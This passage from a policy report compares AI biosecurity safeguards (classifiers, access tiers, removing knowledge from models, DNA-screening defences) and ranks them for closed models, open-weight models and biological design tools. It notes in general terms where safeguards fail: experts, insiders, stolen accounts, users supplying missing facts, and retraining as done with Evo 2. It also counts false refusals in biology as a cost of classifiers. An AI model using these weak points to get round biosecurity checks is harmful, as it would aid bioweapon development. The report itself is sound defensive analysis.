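| Cost | About 1% to 5% of the cost of running models, plus staff | Low for identity checks, higher for reviewing institutions | Under 1% of training computation in the main public test | From free model access to billions for laboratories and factories |
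| Lost benefits | False refusals, mostly in biology | Delay, less privacy, and exclusion of some scientists | Useful biology lost to every user | Very few |
| Speed | Days to months | Months | The next training run | Months for software, years for buildings |
| Resistance to attack | Good against novices, weaker against experts | Weak against insiders and stolen accounts | Slows retraining, but fails if the user supplies the missing facts | Works whichever model the attacker used |
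| Reversibility | Easy to adjust | Easy to suspend, but answers already given cannot be recalled | Difficult after training | Equipment stays useful even if the threat was exaggerated |
| Attackers stopped | Mainly novices using the company's service | People without credentials | Novices and some thieves who lack data or skill | All kinds, though unevenly |

The Frontier Model Forum notes that how well a safeguard works may depend on the kind of model and how developers release it. The best order therefore differs for each of three kinds of model.

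| Kind of model | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed general-purpose model | Classifiers | Access tiers | Defensive applications | Removing knowledge |
| Open-weight general-purpose model | Removing knowledge | Defensive applications | Classifiers and access tiers, on the developer's own service only | – |
| New biological design tool | Access tiers | Defensive applications | Classifiers | Removing knowledge |

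For a company with a closed model and no safeguards, classifiers come first because they can be ready at release and corrected later. Access tiers come next because they give scientists back much of what the classifiers block, and can restrict some material that is now open to everyone. Removing knowledge from the model comes last because approved scientists would lose it too, though it would move up if the company thought someone was likely to steal the model. A company that already has good classifiers and a working access programme would probably prevent more harm by funding defence than by slightly improving either one.

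For an open-weight model, filtering the training data comes first if the new model would be clearly more capable in biology than existing open models. Otherwise an attacker could use an older one, so defensive work should come first. A developer that keeps the weights private can use classifiers and access tiers, which may be worth more than any safeguard it could build into an open model.

Biological design tools mostly increase what skilled people can do, so stopping novices matters less. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), Guerra says that open tools and data, including those from universities, concern her more than the proprietary ones that drug companies already restrict. She suggests tiered access to the data most easily misused, and Owens notes that restrictions risk slowing scientific progress. Tiered access is worth that risk only for a small part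 of the data and only if approval is quick.

Defence comes second for these tools because many of them are already public. Software that screens DNA orders by what a sequence does could catch a dangerous design from any tool, even one without safeguards. Classifiers for biological sequences may eventually rank higher, and Dettman and colleagues include them among their priorities. At present they would work only on tools that developers keep on their own servers, and researchers have tested them much less than classifiers for ordinary text. Filtering comes last because the people most able to use a design tool are also the most able to retrain it, as scientists did with Evo 2.
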